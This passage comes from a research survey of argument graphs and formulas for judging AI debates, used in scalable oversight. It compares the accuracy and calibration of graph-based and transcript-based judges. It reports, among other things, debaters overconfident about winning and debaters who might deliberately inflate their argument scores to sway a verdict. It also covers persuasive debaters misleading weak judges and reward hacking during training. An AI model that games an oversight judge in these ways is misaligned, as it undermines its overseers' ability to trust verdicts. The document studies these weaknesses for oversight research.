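The full method answers 88 more questions correctly than DeepSeek reading the transcript. The lead falls to 20 if DeepSeek supplies the starting score itself, and to 8 with a neutral starting score of 0.5. So without the decision model, the formula is about as accurate as a model reading the transcript. It also does worse than taking the majority of five DeepSeek answers, which probably takes less compute, because a depth-2 graph for a four-speaker debate needs 12 model calls to write the arguments before any are rated.

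The graph seems to add something to the decision model, since the full method beats that model alone by 31 questions. But when the decision model also supplies the ratings, the method gets 10 fewer questions right than the decision model does without any arguments. The formula therefore helped most when it combined the judgments of two different models, and it is unclear how much of the benefit requires a graph. Han and colleagues tested one simple alternative, averaging the two models' direct scores, and found it less accurate than the full method, though they do not report by how much. A stronger alternative would average the decision model's score with the share of DeepSeek's five answers that said yes, because DeepSeek is more accurate when it answers several times.

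Rebuttals added very little to the formula's accuracy. At depth 1, every argument attacks or supports only the root claim, so the graph is just a weighted list of reasons for and against the outcome. The formula got 1,712 questions right from that list and 1,714 after DeepSeek added a second layer, which tripled the number of arguments and linked them to one another. If a graph's value lies in showing which arguments answer which, the formula should have gained much more from the second layer.

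The links can still decide an individual case. In one public debate on whether competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the side in favour gained 19 percentage points of audience support and its opponents lost 4. The decision model gave the side in favour only a 0.385 probability of winning. For the root claim to rise from that starting score to 0.5, the combined support has to exceed the combined attack by about 0.19. The difference was 0.23, enough for the correct verdict, when the graph included two depth-2 arguments attacking the opponents' case. Setting those two links to zero reduced it to 0.17 and made the verdict wrong. The verdict would have been correct either way if the root claim had started at 0.5, so the rebuttals mattered only because the starting score was wrong.

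Rating arguments and links separately helped in both comparisons, by 37 questions with the decision model's score and by 52 with a neutral start. A single rating has to cover both whether the argument is sound and whether it bears on its target.

The source of the arguments may matter more than anything done with them afterwards. The argumentative LLM of Freedman and colleagues also starts the root claim at 0.5 and uses a combined rating, but it asks one model for reasons for and against the claim instead of writing arguments from each speaker's perspective. It got 1,413 questions right at depth 2, compared with 1,582 for the speaker-based graph under the same scoring. The graphs also differ in size and shape, so the speakers' perspectives may not explain the whole difference of 169 questions, but that difference is still more than ten times the one between reading a transcript and reading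 a graph. Even a plain count of the speakers' arguments that support the outcome and those that attack it reached 71.82%.

### Results for each collection

Han and colleagues report results by kind of debate for the transcript methods and the formula, but only pooled results for the judges that read the argument texts or the graph. Their results therefore don't show whether the graph helped with some kinds of debate and hurt with others.

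| Collection and question | Questions | DeepSeek, transcript | DeepSeek, majority of five | Decision model | Formula, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View: did these replies change the poster's mind? | 498 | 68.5% | 69.1% | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| DebateArt: did the "pro" side win? | 94 | 70.2% | 74.5% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| CEDAR, Chinese debates: did the affirmative side win? | 489 | 58.3% | 60.1% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
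| Intelligence Squared: did the side in favour gain more support? | 105 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| US Supreme Court: did the petitioner win? | 500 | 77.0% | 83.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| Wikipedia deletion discussions: did editors choose this outcome? | 500 | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The formula answers 88 more questions correctly than DeepSeek reading the transcript, and 47 of those come from CEDAR, where the decision model alone is 40 ahead of DeepSeek. The formula's lead over the decision model is 31 questions, 22 of them from the Supreme Court collection, where the majority of five DeepSeek answers does better than the formula. The formula seems to benefit from whichever model is stronger on a given collection, as one would expect from almost any sensible way of combining two models.

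The Wikipedia questions are too easy to show much difference between methods. Editors in these discussions usually say which outcome they want, so a model can answer most questions by seeing which outcome had more support. Every transcript method and both depths of the formula got at least 97% of these questions right. Because they make up almost a quarter of the total, including them in the pooled results raises every method's accuracy and narrows the gaps between methods.

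At the other extreme, 60% on only 105 Intelligence Squared debates is barely distinguishable from guessing. The much older statistical model of Wang and colleagues reached 74% on debates from the same series. Han and colleagues do not report how often each answer was correct, so for most collections we also cannot tell how well a method would score by always giving the more common answer. Only the Wikipedia questions are evenly split by design.

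Memorization may also affect the results. Supreme Court decisions are public, so a model may have learned the outcome in training even if it was removed from the text. A transcript with names and details would make a case easier to recognize than a few rewritten arguments would, which could favour the transcript judge.

### What the outcomes and the generated arguments leave untested

The reference answers record which side won, not which side was right, and winning depends partly on things that a graph removes. In the appendices to *Large Language Model-Empowered Debate Outcome Prediction via Argument Quality Assessment*, classifiers predicted the winners of Chinese-language team debates from ratings of three qualities: how well each argument supported its side, how well it responded to the opponent, and its linguistic style. Averaged over four types of classifier, accuracy was 63.7% with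 style alone, 59.8% with responsiveness alone and 51.1% with support alone. Style and responsiveness together gave 66.0%, slightly more than all three together.

Links between arguments should make responsiveness visible, so a graph could help predict winners like these. But rewriting each speaker's case as a short argument also removes much of the style, which was the better predictor. A judge reading the graph could lose as much from the missing style as it gains from the links, and so perform about as well as one reading the transcript. On questions with a true answer, where style is mostly a distraction, adding links and removing style might both help.

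The way DeepSeek generated the arguments also limits the test. DeepSeek chose the target of each argument as it wrote it, which favored graphs because there were no links to recover from a transcript and few of the extraction errors that make real graphs unreliable. But the resulting graph does not record who answered whom. Each speaker gets exactly one attack and one support at depth 2, however many points that speaker made or ignored. If the second bridge debater never answered the report of cracks, DeepSeek could write the missing answer for them, and the graph would hide the dropped point it is supposed to reveal.

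The root claims also push the arguments away from the subject of the debate. In the debate about drugs in sport, one rebuttal was that an opponent's emotional stories might only please people who already agreed, rather than win over undecided voters. That is a sensible point when predicting an audience's reaction, but it has no bearing on whether sports should accept the drugs. A judge in an AI safety debate would need arguments about the question being debated.

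### Giving a model the result of the calculation

A model could also receive the result of a formal calculation and then make the decision itself. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) tried an early version of this in *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* A compressed version of the small model Mistral 7B writes three short replies to a user's request, with three supporting arguments for each, then looks for contradictions among them. A solver treats the contradictions as attacks and uses the grounded procedure described earlier to find which arguments survive. If none do, it switches to a more permissive rule. Mistral then receives the request again, with a summary of the surviving arguments, and writes the final reply.

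The test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, with GPT-4 grading each reply from 1 to 10. With the argumentation step, the average rose from 5.96 to 6.09. The largest gains were in the humanities (0.35) and in science and engineering (0.25), while writing and role-play got slightly worse and mathematics did not change. The total gain was 20 points over 160 graded replies, which could easily come from variation in the grading. Castagna and colleagues sometimes had to correct for inconsistent grades by asking GPT-4 several times and taking the most common score. They also did not test a version that gave Mistral all the arguments without the solver's selection, so drafting some ideas first may have been enough to produce the gain. The experiment showed that the approach was workable, but it did not include debates or verdicts.

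Han and colleagues test a similar idea with their Qlt-Arg method. A model rates the credibility of each item, and when two items contradict, the more credible one attacks the other. The final model receives all the items, their ratings and a list of those that survive the attacks. On the six debate collections, Qlt-Arg scored 75.48% at depth 1 and 75.39% at depth 2, about the same as showing the model the graph.

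The method was designed for checking facts against retrieved web pages, where the reference answer states whether a claim is true. One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline said it had, but according to the article beneath it, vomiting had torn the oesophagus. Given only the passages, DeepSeek answered "yes". The article received a higher credibility rating than its headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the headline was dropped from the list, and DeepSeek then correctly answered "no".

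The average results with ten retrieved passages per question are less clear. CONFACT has about 610 questions, and the other two sets have about 200 each.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek also sees the ratings and the surviving items | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| A decision model reads the passages | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
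| Formula | 69.5% | 76.4% | 84.0% |

The formula loses its advantage on these questions, doing worse than the decision model on all three sets and worse than DeepSeek on two of them. Its success at predicting who wins may therefore not carry over to judging what is true. However, the passages are not debates, and the formula is the quadratic energy version instead of DF-QuAD, so the results do not show how a formula would do on debates with a true answer.

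On CONFACT, Han and colleagues also tested the ratings and the list of surviving passages separately. DeepSeek scored 78.2% with neither, 78.5% with the ratings, 76.7% with the list and 80.3% with both. The list alone didn't help, perhaps because it shows the model which passages failed but not why. In 73% of the questions, every passage survived, so the list gave DeepSeek no useful information.

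A rule that applied the method only when the solver rejected at least one passage, and used plain reading otherwise, was 0.2 to 3.1 points more accurate than plain reading alone on all three sets, with either five or ten passages. Most of these gains are within sampling error, but the rule makes sense because a graph without any effective attack gives a judge little information.

### A formula and a judge on the same discussion

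*ARGORA*, a system by Jin and colleagues, evaluates the same discussion with both a formula and a transcript judge, using questions with known correct answers. Three copies of GPT-4o mini answer a multiple-choice question and argue about the answers. Each answer is the root of its own tree of supports and attacks. The formula computes each answer's final strength, and the strongest answer wins. Separately, GPT-4o mini reads the answers and a compressed transcript, without the graph or its scores, and states its confidence in each answer.

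If the judge and the formula disagree, the judge can overrule the formula only if it is at least as confident in its choice as the formula is in its own. Deleting a single link must also make the formula agree with the judge. The deletion must bring the formula's scores closer to the judge's without disturbing the rest of the graph too much.

Overruling the formula made almost no difference. With DF-QuAD, it produced a net gain of two correct answers over 2,454 questions: two more on a set of medical questions, one more on graduate-level science, one fewer on a general knowledge test, and no change on the other four sets. The judge and the formula could still differ considerably in accuracy, because the conditions for overruling are very restrictive. The main results do not include the judge's accuracy on its own.

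The system does offer some evidence that supporting and attacking arguments can improve on a model's initial judgment. Jin and colleagues compared the answer that had the highest base score with the one that had the highest final strength. The arguments corrected more answers than they made wrong on six of the seven sets, all except a set of puzzles about where people believe objects to be. This is better evidence for argument graphs than the results on recorded winners, because the reference answers are true and the arguments come from the discussion itself. But GPT-4o mini also scored the supporting and attacking arguments, so the improvement may come from asking it for many small judgments instead of one, as with the rankings of Misra and colleagues.

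## Whether confidence is better calibrated

A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Good calibration helps people decide which verdicts to check, and it matters in training when debaters are rewarded according to the judge's confidence. No published experiment appears to have compared the calibration of a graph-reading judge with that of a transcript judge. Han and colleagues tested both kinds of judge but report only accuracy. The available evidence comes from computed verdicts, whose strengths look like probabilities, and from judges and debaters who state their confidence in ordinary prose debates.

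### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives to a claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from groups of verdicts with similar confidence. It is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by group size.

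Suppose a judge gives the root claim a 90% chance of being true in five debates and a 60% chance in five others, and three claims in each group are true:

```
Brier score, 90% group:  (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 5 = 0.33
Brier score, 60% group:  (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24
Brier score, all ten:    (0.33 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.285
ECE:                     0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15
```

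This judge is right 60% of the time, but its Brier score is worse than that of a judge that always assigns 50%, because its two confident mistakes raise the score so much. A judge that assigned 60% in all ten debates would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, although it would not distinguish between the claims. A low ECE is therefore not enough to make a judge useful. The Brier score also depends on how well a judge separates true claims from false ones.

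### Why the root claim's strength is not a probability

DF-QuAD gave the claim that the bridge is unsafe a final strength of 0.76. For that number to be a calibrated probability, about 76% of the root claims that receive it would have to be true, and the formula does not ensure this.

One reason is that the base scores are guesses, and calculating precisely from them does not make them more accurate. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses a QBAF to choose between candidate decisions. In its worked example, the calculation is accurate to within about 0.0000001 per argument, but the paper warns that this shows numerical stability, not calibration.

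DF-QuAD also treats related arguments as if they were independent. Suppose a model splits the report of cracks into two paraphrases, "inspectors found cracks in two supports" and "an inspection revealed cracking in two of the supports", and gives each a score of 0.8. Their combined support is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.96
```

The strength of the root claim rises from 0.76 to 0.84. If nobody had mentioned the load test, it would rise from 0.90 to 0.98. If these strengths were probabilities, the second rise would mean that the chance of the bridge being safe had dropped from one in ten to one in fifty without any new evidence.

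The same calculation gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. If two inspectors work separately and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 96%. But two paraphrases of one report are right or wrong together, so the chance stays at 80%.

Researchers in formal argumentation have known about this problem for years. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues note in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* that arguments often overlap. Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, add a step that reduces the strength of similar attackers before combining them. In one of their examples, a claim is attacked by two identical arguments and a third that partly overlaps with them. A formula that ignores similarity gives the claim a strength of 0.25. If the overlap is one half,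 the adjusted formula gives 0.40, because it drops the duplicate and counts only the new part of the third argument. Applied to the two paraphrases about the bridge, the same step would bring their combined support back to 0.8. But the framework covers only attacks, and someone still has to measure how similar the arguments are.

In small graphs, the strength can instead be too close to 0.5. With one supporter, one attacker and a starting score of 0.5, the root claim's strength is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two arguments' scores. Models tend to rate most arguments highly, so this difference can be small. A supporter scored 0.9 and an attacker scored 0.8 give a strength of only 0.55, even if the model could have answered the question with near certainty. Whether the formula is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends partly on the number of arguments on each side.

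### Fitting the strengths to outcomes

The formula was also never fitted to outcomes. In their 2024 experiments, Freedman and colleagues did not even tune or test the 0.5 threshold for calling a claim true.

A later paper, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), does train the base scores on known answers. Its scorer, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, is trained on claims labelled true, false or uncertain. The scorer rates each argument, DF-QuAD uses the ratings to compute the claim's strength, and training reduces the squared difference between that strength and a target of 1 for true, 0 for false or 0.5 for uncertain. For true and false claims, this is the same penalty as the Brier score.

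With the arguments held fixed, the best trained scorer raised accuracy on 750 claims from 58.5% to 67.7%. A model trained to answer directly reached 65.9%. On a second dataset, AVeriTeC, the same scorer raised average accuracy across the three labels from 40.6% to 46.0%, while the best direct method reached 48.5%. The main results do not include a calibration measure, so they do not show whether claims given a strength of 0.76 are true 76% of the time.

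Training also made the scores less sensitive to wording. Across paraphrases of the same argument, score variance was 0.008, compared with 0.013 for a simple prompt. Double counting remains, because the scorer rates each argument separately and cannot detect when one repeats another.

The scores that work best in the formula may also describe the arguments poorly. The scorer with 67.7% accuracy ranked arguments by quality less well than the simple prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.88. Additional training on ranking and paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell to 58.4%.

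A simpler option is to leave the scores alone and correct the final number. Platt scaling uses examples with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied it to DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence on a set of texts from the US Federal Open Market Committee. ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.031, but the Brier score fell only from 0.282 to 0.244, barely better than always saying 50%. The corrected confidence matched how often the model was right overall, but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

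Researchers could apply the same correction to root-claim strengths. This would fix strengths that are generally too high or too low. It could not distinguish the debates in which a repeated argument had inflated the strength, because claims with the same strength always receive the same corrected probability.

### Four ways to score the arguments

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) reports Brier scores for computed verdicts. It uses the method and the three sets of claims from Freedman and colleagues' 2024 experiments. The models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, are small by current standards.

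The experiment compared four ways to set the arguments' base scores. The simplest, direct prompting, asks the model how confident it is in the argument, from 0% to 100%. The other three generate ten samples and measure how well they agree:

- Semantic entropy groups samples with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread across the groups.
- Eccentricity uses a second model to estimate how strongly the samples imply one another, then measures how far they lie from their common centre.
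- LUQ compares how strongly the samples imply one another with how strongly they contradict one another.

The experiment has 36 configurations, one for each combination of three models, three sets of claims, two graph depths and two ways to set the claim's starting score. The researchers ran semantic entropy in only 24 of them, because it needs word probabilities that they could not get from GPT-4o mini.

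Direct prompting had the best accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. It had the best Brier score in only 18, compared with 9 for LUQ, 7 for semantic entropy and 2 for eccentricity. Those 18 included 10 of the 12 configurations with GPT-4o mini, but only 8 of the 24 with the two smaller models.

The table shows results for direct prompting with one argument on each side.

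| Model and claims | Accuracy, claim starts at 0.5 | Brier score | Accuracy, model scores the claim | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TruthfulClaim | 62.6% | 0.217 | 66.4% | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1, StrategyClaim | 59.4% | 0.239 | 60.0% | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1, MedClaim | 59.4% | 0.243 | 60.6% | 0.274 |
| Gemma 2, TruthfulClaim | 68.2% | 0.234 | 73.2% | 0.209 |
| Gemma 2, StrategyClaim | 65.6% | 0.239 | 70.8% | 0.240 |
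| Gemma 2, MedClaim | 59.6% | 0.297 | 57.8% | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 74.8% | 0.170 | 81.6% | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 64.6% | 0.204 | 74.2% | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 63.8% | 0.220 | 71.8% | 0.187 |

Having Llama score the claim raised its accuracy but worsened its Brier score on all three sets, so choosing the setting by accuracy alone would give worse probabilities. This is probably because a high or low starting score keeps the final strength far from 0.5, so each mistake adds more to the Brier score. GPT-4o mini improved on both measures, presumably because its scores for the claim were more reliable.

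Direct prompting had a worse Brier score than a constant 50% forecast in 11 of the 36 configurations, all with Llama or Gemma. One of these was Gemma on MedClaim with the deeper graph and a neutral start. There, direct prompting was the most accurate of the four methods, at 57.6%, but had the worst Brier score, 0.328.

Adding rebuttals as a second layer of arguments made the Brier score worse in 13 of 18 comparisons and better in 2, although most changes were small. Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration once and tested only the accuracy differences for statistical significance.

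The comparison also somewhat favours direct prompting. The other methods produce raw numbers that may fall outside 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 equal groups and spread the groups across that range. This gives some arguments scores near 0 and others near 1, even if all are good. The researchers acknowledge that this step probably harmed calibration.

None of these results show whether a graph improves calibration. The Brier scores cover only the four scoring methods, not a transcript judge or a direct answer. Freedman and colleagues (2024) report only accuracy for the models' stated confidence without arguments. When the model scores the claim, its starting score is already a forecast, so comparing that forecast's Brier score with the final strength's would show what the arguments added. This comparison would need no new model runs.

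### When the formula overrules a confident prediction

Han and colleagues compare predictions before and after applying the formula, but they count correct answers instead of scoring probabilities. The root claim's starting score is the decision model's probability for that claim. They group the questions by how far this probability is from 0.5 in either direction, so a claim given 0.1 counts as a prediction, with 0.9 confidence, that the claim is false.

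The formula helped most when the decision model's confidence was close to 0.5. When confidence was 0.8 or more, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. This lowered accuracy by 0.63 percentage points, so this group must have contained about 1,270 of the 2,186 questions. Since the formula gained 31 correct answers overall, it must have gained 39 on the other 900 or so, an improvement of about 4 percentage points.

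The formula's design explains part of this pattern. A root claim that starts at 0.55 falls below 0.5 once the combined attack exceeds the combined support by about 0.09, while one that starts at 0.9 needs a difference of about 0.44. The formula therefore reversed only 58 confident predictions, fewer than 5% of them, and 25 of those reversals were correct. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 33 would occur by chance about one time in three, so this is weak evidence that the formula does harm, but there is no sign that it helps with confident predictions.

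One simple rule would be to build a graph only when the decision model's confidence is below 0.8. On these questions, the rule would have given 8 more correct answers than using the formula every time, and avoided building more than half of the graphs. It would need testing on new debates, because the cut-off comes from the same results. The breakdown shows that the decision model's confidence helps predict when the formula will be useful, but it doesn't show whether the final strengths are calibrated.

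### Confidence after reading a transcript

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when asked to state its confidence in its verdicts on debate transcripts. Training it on human judgments of earlier debates made it more accurate and better calibrated. The best results came from using the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name as the next word, rather than the confidence it wrote out. Before training, these probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1.

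The researchers needed good calibration because the judge's confidence was the reward for training the debaters. If a judge gives nearly every winner 99%, a debater that barely wins gets almost the same reward as one that wins easily, which weakens the training signal. Using a root claim's strength as the reward would cause the same problem if repeated arguments pushed that strength close to 1.

Newer models may do better, so GPT-4 Turbo's overconfidence is a poor guide to current judges. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a method for getting judges to state their confidence improved calibration on three benchmarks. Leading models released after 2025 kept their accuracy with this method, while older ones lost some. Suitable measures of calibration include the five, ECE and the Brier score among them, that *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied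 to 14 models on JudgeBench, a test for model judges.

Direct evidence shows that a prose debate can help human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people stated their confidence before and after reading. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. With consultancy, people also became clearly overconfident when they stated high confidence. An argument graph would therefore have to improve on a format that already helps people, at least on the claims in that study.

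### Debaters who expect to win

Language-model debaters overestimate their chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models took part in 60 debates on policy motions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of their three speeches. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%. Average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of at least 75%.

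The pattern persisted when models debated copies of themselves, so differences in ability don't explain it. In those debates, confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. A prompt to consider why the opponent might win limited the increase to about 3 points, but average confidence still ended at 70%.

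The study could not measure how often stated confidence matched actual wins, because the model judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves. The excess over 100% is still clear evidence of overconfidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Overconfidence about winning would matter if debaters set the base scores of their own arguments. A debater that overestimates its chance of winning may well overestimate its arguments too, though these are different judgments. The more overconfident debater would then have an advantage. Suppose each side has one argument, and a fair score is 0.6 for the supporting argument and 0.5 for the opposing one. From a neutral starting score, the claim's strength is 0.55. If the opponent rates its own argument 0.8, the strength falls to 0.40 and the verdict changes, although neither argument has changed.

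If both sides inflate their scores, the errors may not cancel out. With one argument on each side, two scores of 0.95 produce a tie and hide any difference in quality. In the bridge debate, setting all three debaters' arguments to 0.95 raises the root claim's strength from 0.76 to 0.95. The last reply, that the test skipped the cracked supports, has no attacker, so at 0.95 it reduces the strength of the load-test argument to almost nothing. Inflated scores thus increase the advantage of replying last.

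Debaters trained to win would also have a reason to inflate their scores deliberately. The guarantee that lets a person contest a verdict by correcting a score also means that a debater never hurts its case by giving a score of 1 to every argument that helps its side.

The obvious safeguard is to have a separate decision model score the arguments, as *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests, so that an argument's author does not assess it. This may reduce accuracy, as it did when Han and colleagues had their decision model rate arguments written by DeepSeek. For debates about future events, *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) proposes using each participant's past Brier scores to limit the strength of their arguments, so that a debater with a record of overconfidence has less influence on the verdict. But this requires past questions whose answers are now known, and in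 AI safety debates the answers may be hard to check.

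## Whether verdicts depend less on debater strength

If both debaters become more persuasive, the judge may find the truth more easily, because each debater is better at exposing the other's mistakes. If only the debater defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive, the judge will probably make more mistakes. Most transcript experiments use evenly matched debaters, and they suggest that extra strength on both sides does little harm and sometimes helps. There is much less evidence on uneven matches. None of these experiments compared judges reading transcripts with judges reading graphs, so we don't know whether a graph makes verdicts less dependent on debater strength.

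### How researchers measure strength

The usual measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Researchers hold a tournament in which different debaters argue against each other before the same judge, with each debater taking both sides of every question. This is known as cross-play. They then choose the ratings *E* that best predict the results:

```
predicted win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1) / 400))
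```

A debater with the same rating as its opponent is expected to win 50% of debates, one rated 100 points higher 64%, and one rated 400 points higher 91%. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, so the rating measures how persuasive the debater is, whether or not its answer is true.

Researchers vary debater strength by using larger or newer models, or by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge.

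Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Some invented ratings show why this is useful. Suppose a weak debater is rated 0 when it defends the correct answer and −50 when it defends the wrong one, while a strong debater is rated 200 and 100. The formula then predicts how often the judge will be right:

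| Defends the correct answer | Defends the wrong answer | Predicted verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0) | Weak (−50) | 57% |
| Strong (200) | Strong (100) | 64% |
| Weak (0) | Strong (100) | 36% |

Judge accuracy rises when both debaters improve, but falls well below chance when only the debater defending the wrong answer improves. Good results with evenly matched debaters therefore don't guarantee good results when one is stronger.

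### When both debaters get stronger

Khan and colleagues used reading questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not see. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Twenty debaters, built from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Claude, were rated in a tournament on 291 questions. Each then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters had higher ratings. With GPT-4 Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

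This is probably because debaters with higher overall ratings gained more from defending the correct answer. Part of their strength came from better evidence, since they used more genuine quotes.

Weaker debaters also made human judges less accurate. Accuracy was lower with Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (−60) than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, the strongest of which was rated 141. But results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, despite the 139-point gap in their ratings. Those ratings came from model judges, and people may find different things persuasive.

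*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller effect in a broader test, which compared five debaters on tasks that included reading, mathematics and logic. Stronger debaters again raised accuracy when the judge could not see the source text, but accuracy hardly varied with debater strength when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Best-of-4 selection raised a debater's rating, a measure of persuasiveness, without significantly improving verdicts.

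Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters. They rated each model in both roles and compared the ratings with its general ability, measured by public votes on the website Chatbot Arena. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. The pattern was similar on the collection of reading questions that Khan and colleagues had used, although Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters raised accuracy. Stronger matched debaters did not make the judge less accurate in either study.

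Engels and colleagues also estimated how likely a chain of supervision is to succeed, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and at most 13.5% for the three other methods they studied. The estimate for debate assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

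Training is a harder test, because it rewards debaters directly for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's performance stayed stable even though it was weaker than the model being trained. The trained model's accuracy levelled off below that reached by training on answers that a program could check. The researchers could not explain either result, and they warn that a judge much less similar to the debaters might fail in different ways.

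### When the judge is much weaker

Debate might also stop working if the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In their debates, a critic assesses a proposed answer. They measured the gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, which has no critic. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers.

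| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

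The "alone" columns show how many problems each model solved without help. The debater's lead on this measure does not predict the gain. The lead was about 9 points both for the largest Qwen model, whose critic helped a great deal, and for gpt-oss, whose critic barely helped. Elasky and colleagues found that the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

The judge's behaviour was a better guide. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the share of gpt-oss's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposed program failed when the input was zero. The judge then drew up a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for zero that it did not have. A graph would not have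 helped, because the judge had already noticed the critic's attack and failed to test it.

Copies of the same model played both roles, and the critic chose its own position, so the experiment never had a strong debater defend a wrong answer against a weaker opponent.

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and varied the judge. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest judges, was right 72.3% of the time before reading the debates and 47.5% afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. Evenly matched debaters can evidently mislead a judge too weak to follow them.

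### When only the wrong side gets stronger

Consultancy is the most extreme mismatch because the judge hears no opponent. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Verdicts became less accurate as best-of-N selection made consultants more persuasive, but more accurate as it made debaters more persuasive. This suggests that persuasiveness helps the judge only if an opponent can match it.

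There is less evidence about opponents who are present but weaker. Khan and colleagues' tournament included uneven matches, but they used those results to calculate ratings. They measured judge accuracy in debates between identical copies of a debater, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines it the same way. The clearest sign of the danger of uneven matches comes from Ng and colleagues' transcript debates, where accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the correct answer and which spoke first.

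Even when debaters were equally strong, wrong verdicts came mainly from a poor defence of the correct answer. Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong in 12% of debates, sometimes for more than one reason. In 67% of these errors, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to its opponent. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence.

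The natural advantage of the truth may also shrink. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for a true claim helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, and suggests that this advantage may fall further as AI systems become more persuasive. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. But nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so a competent opponent might restore some of the advantage.

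### What a graph might change

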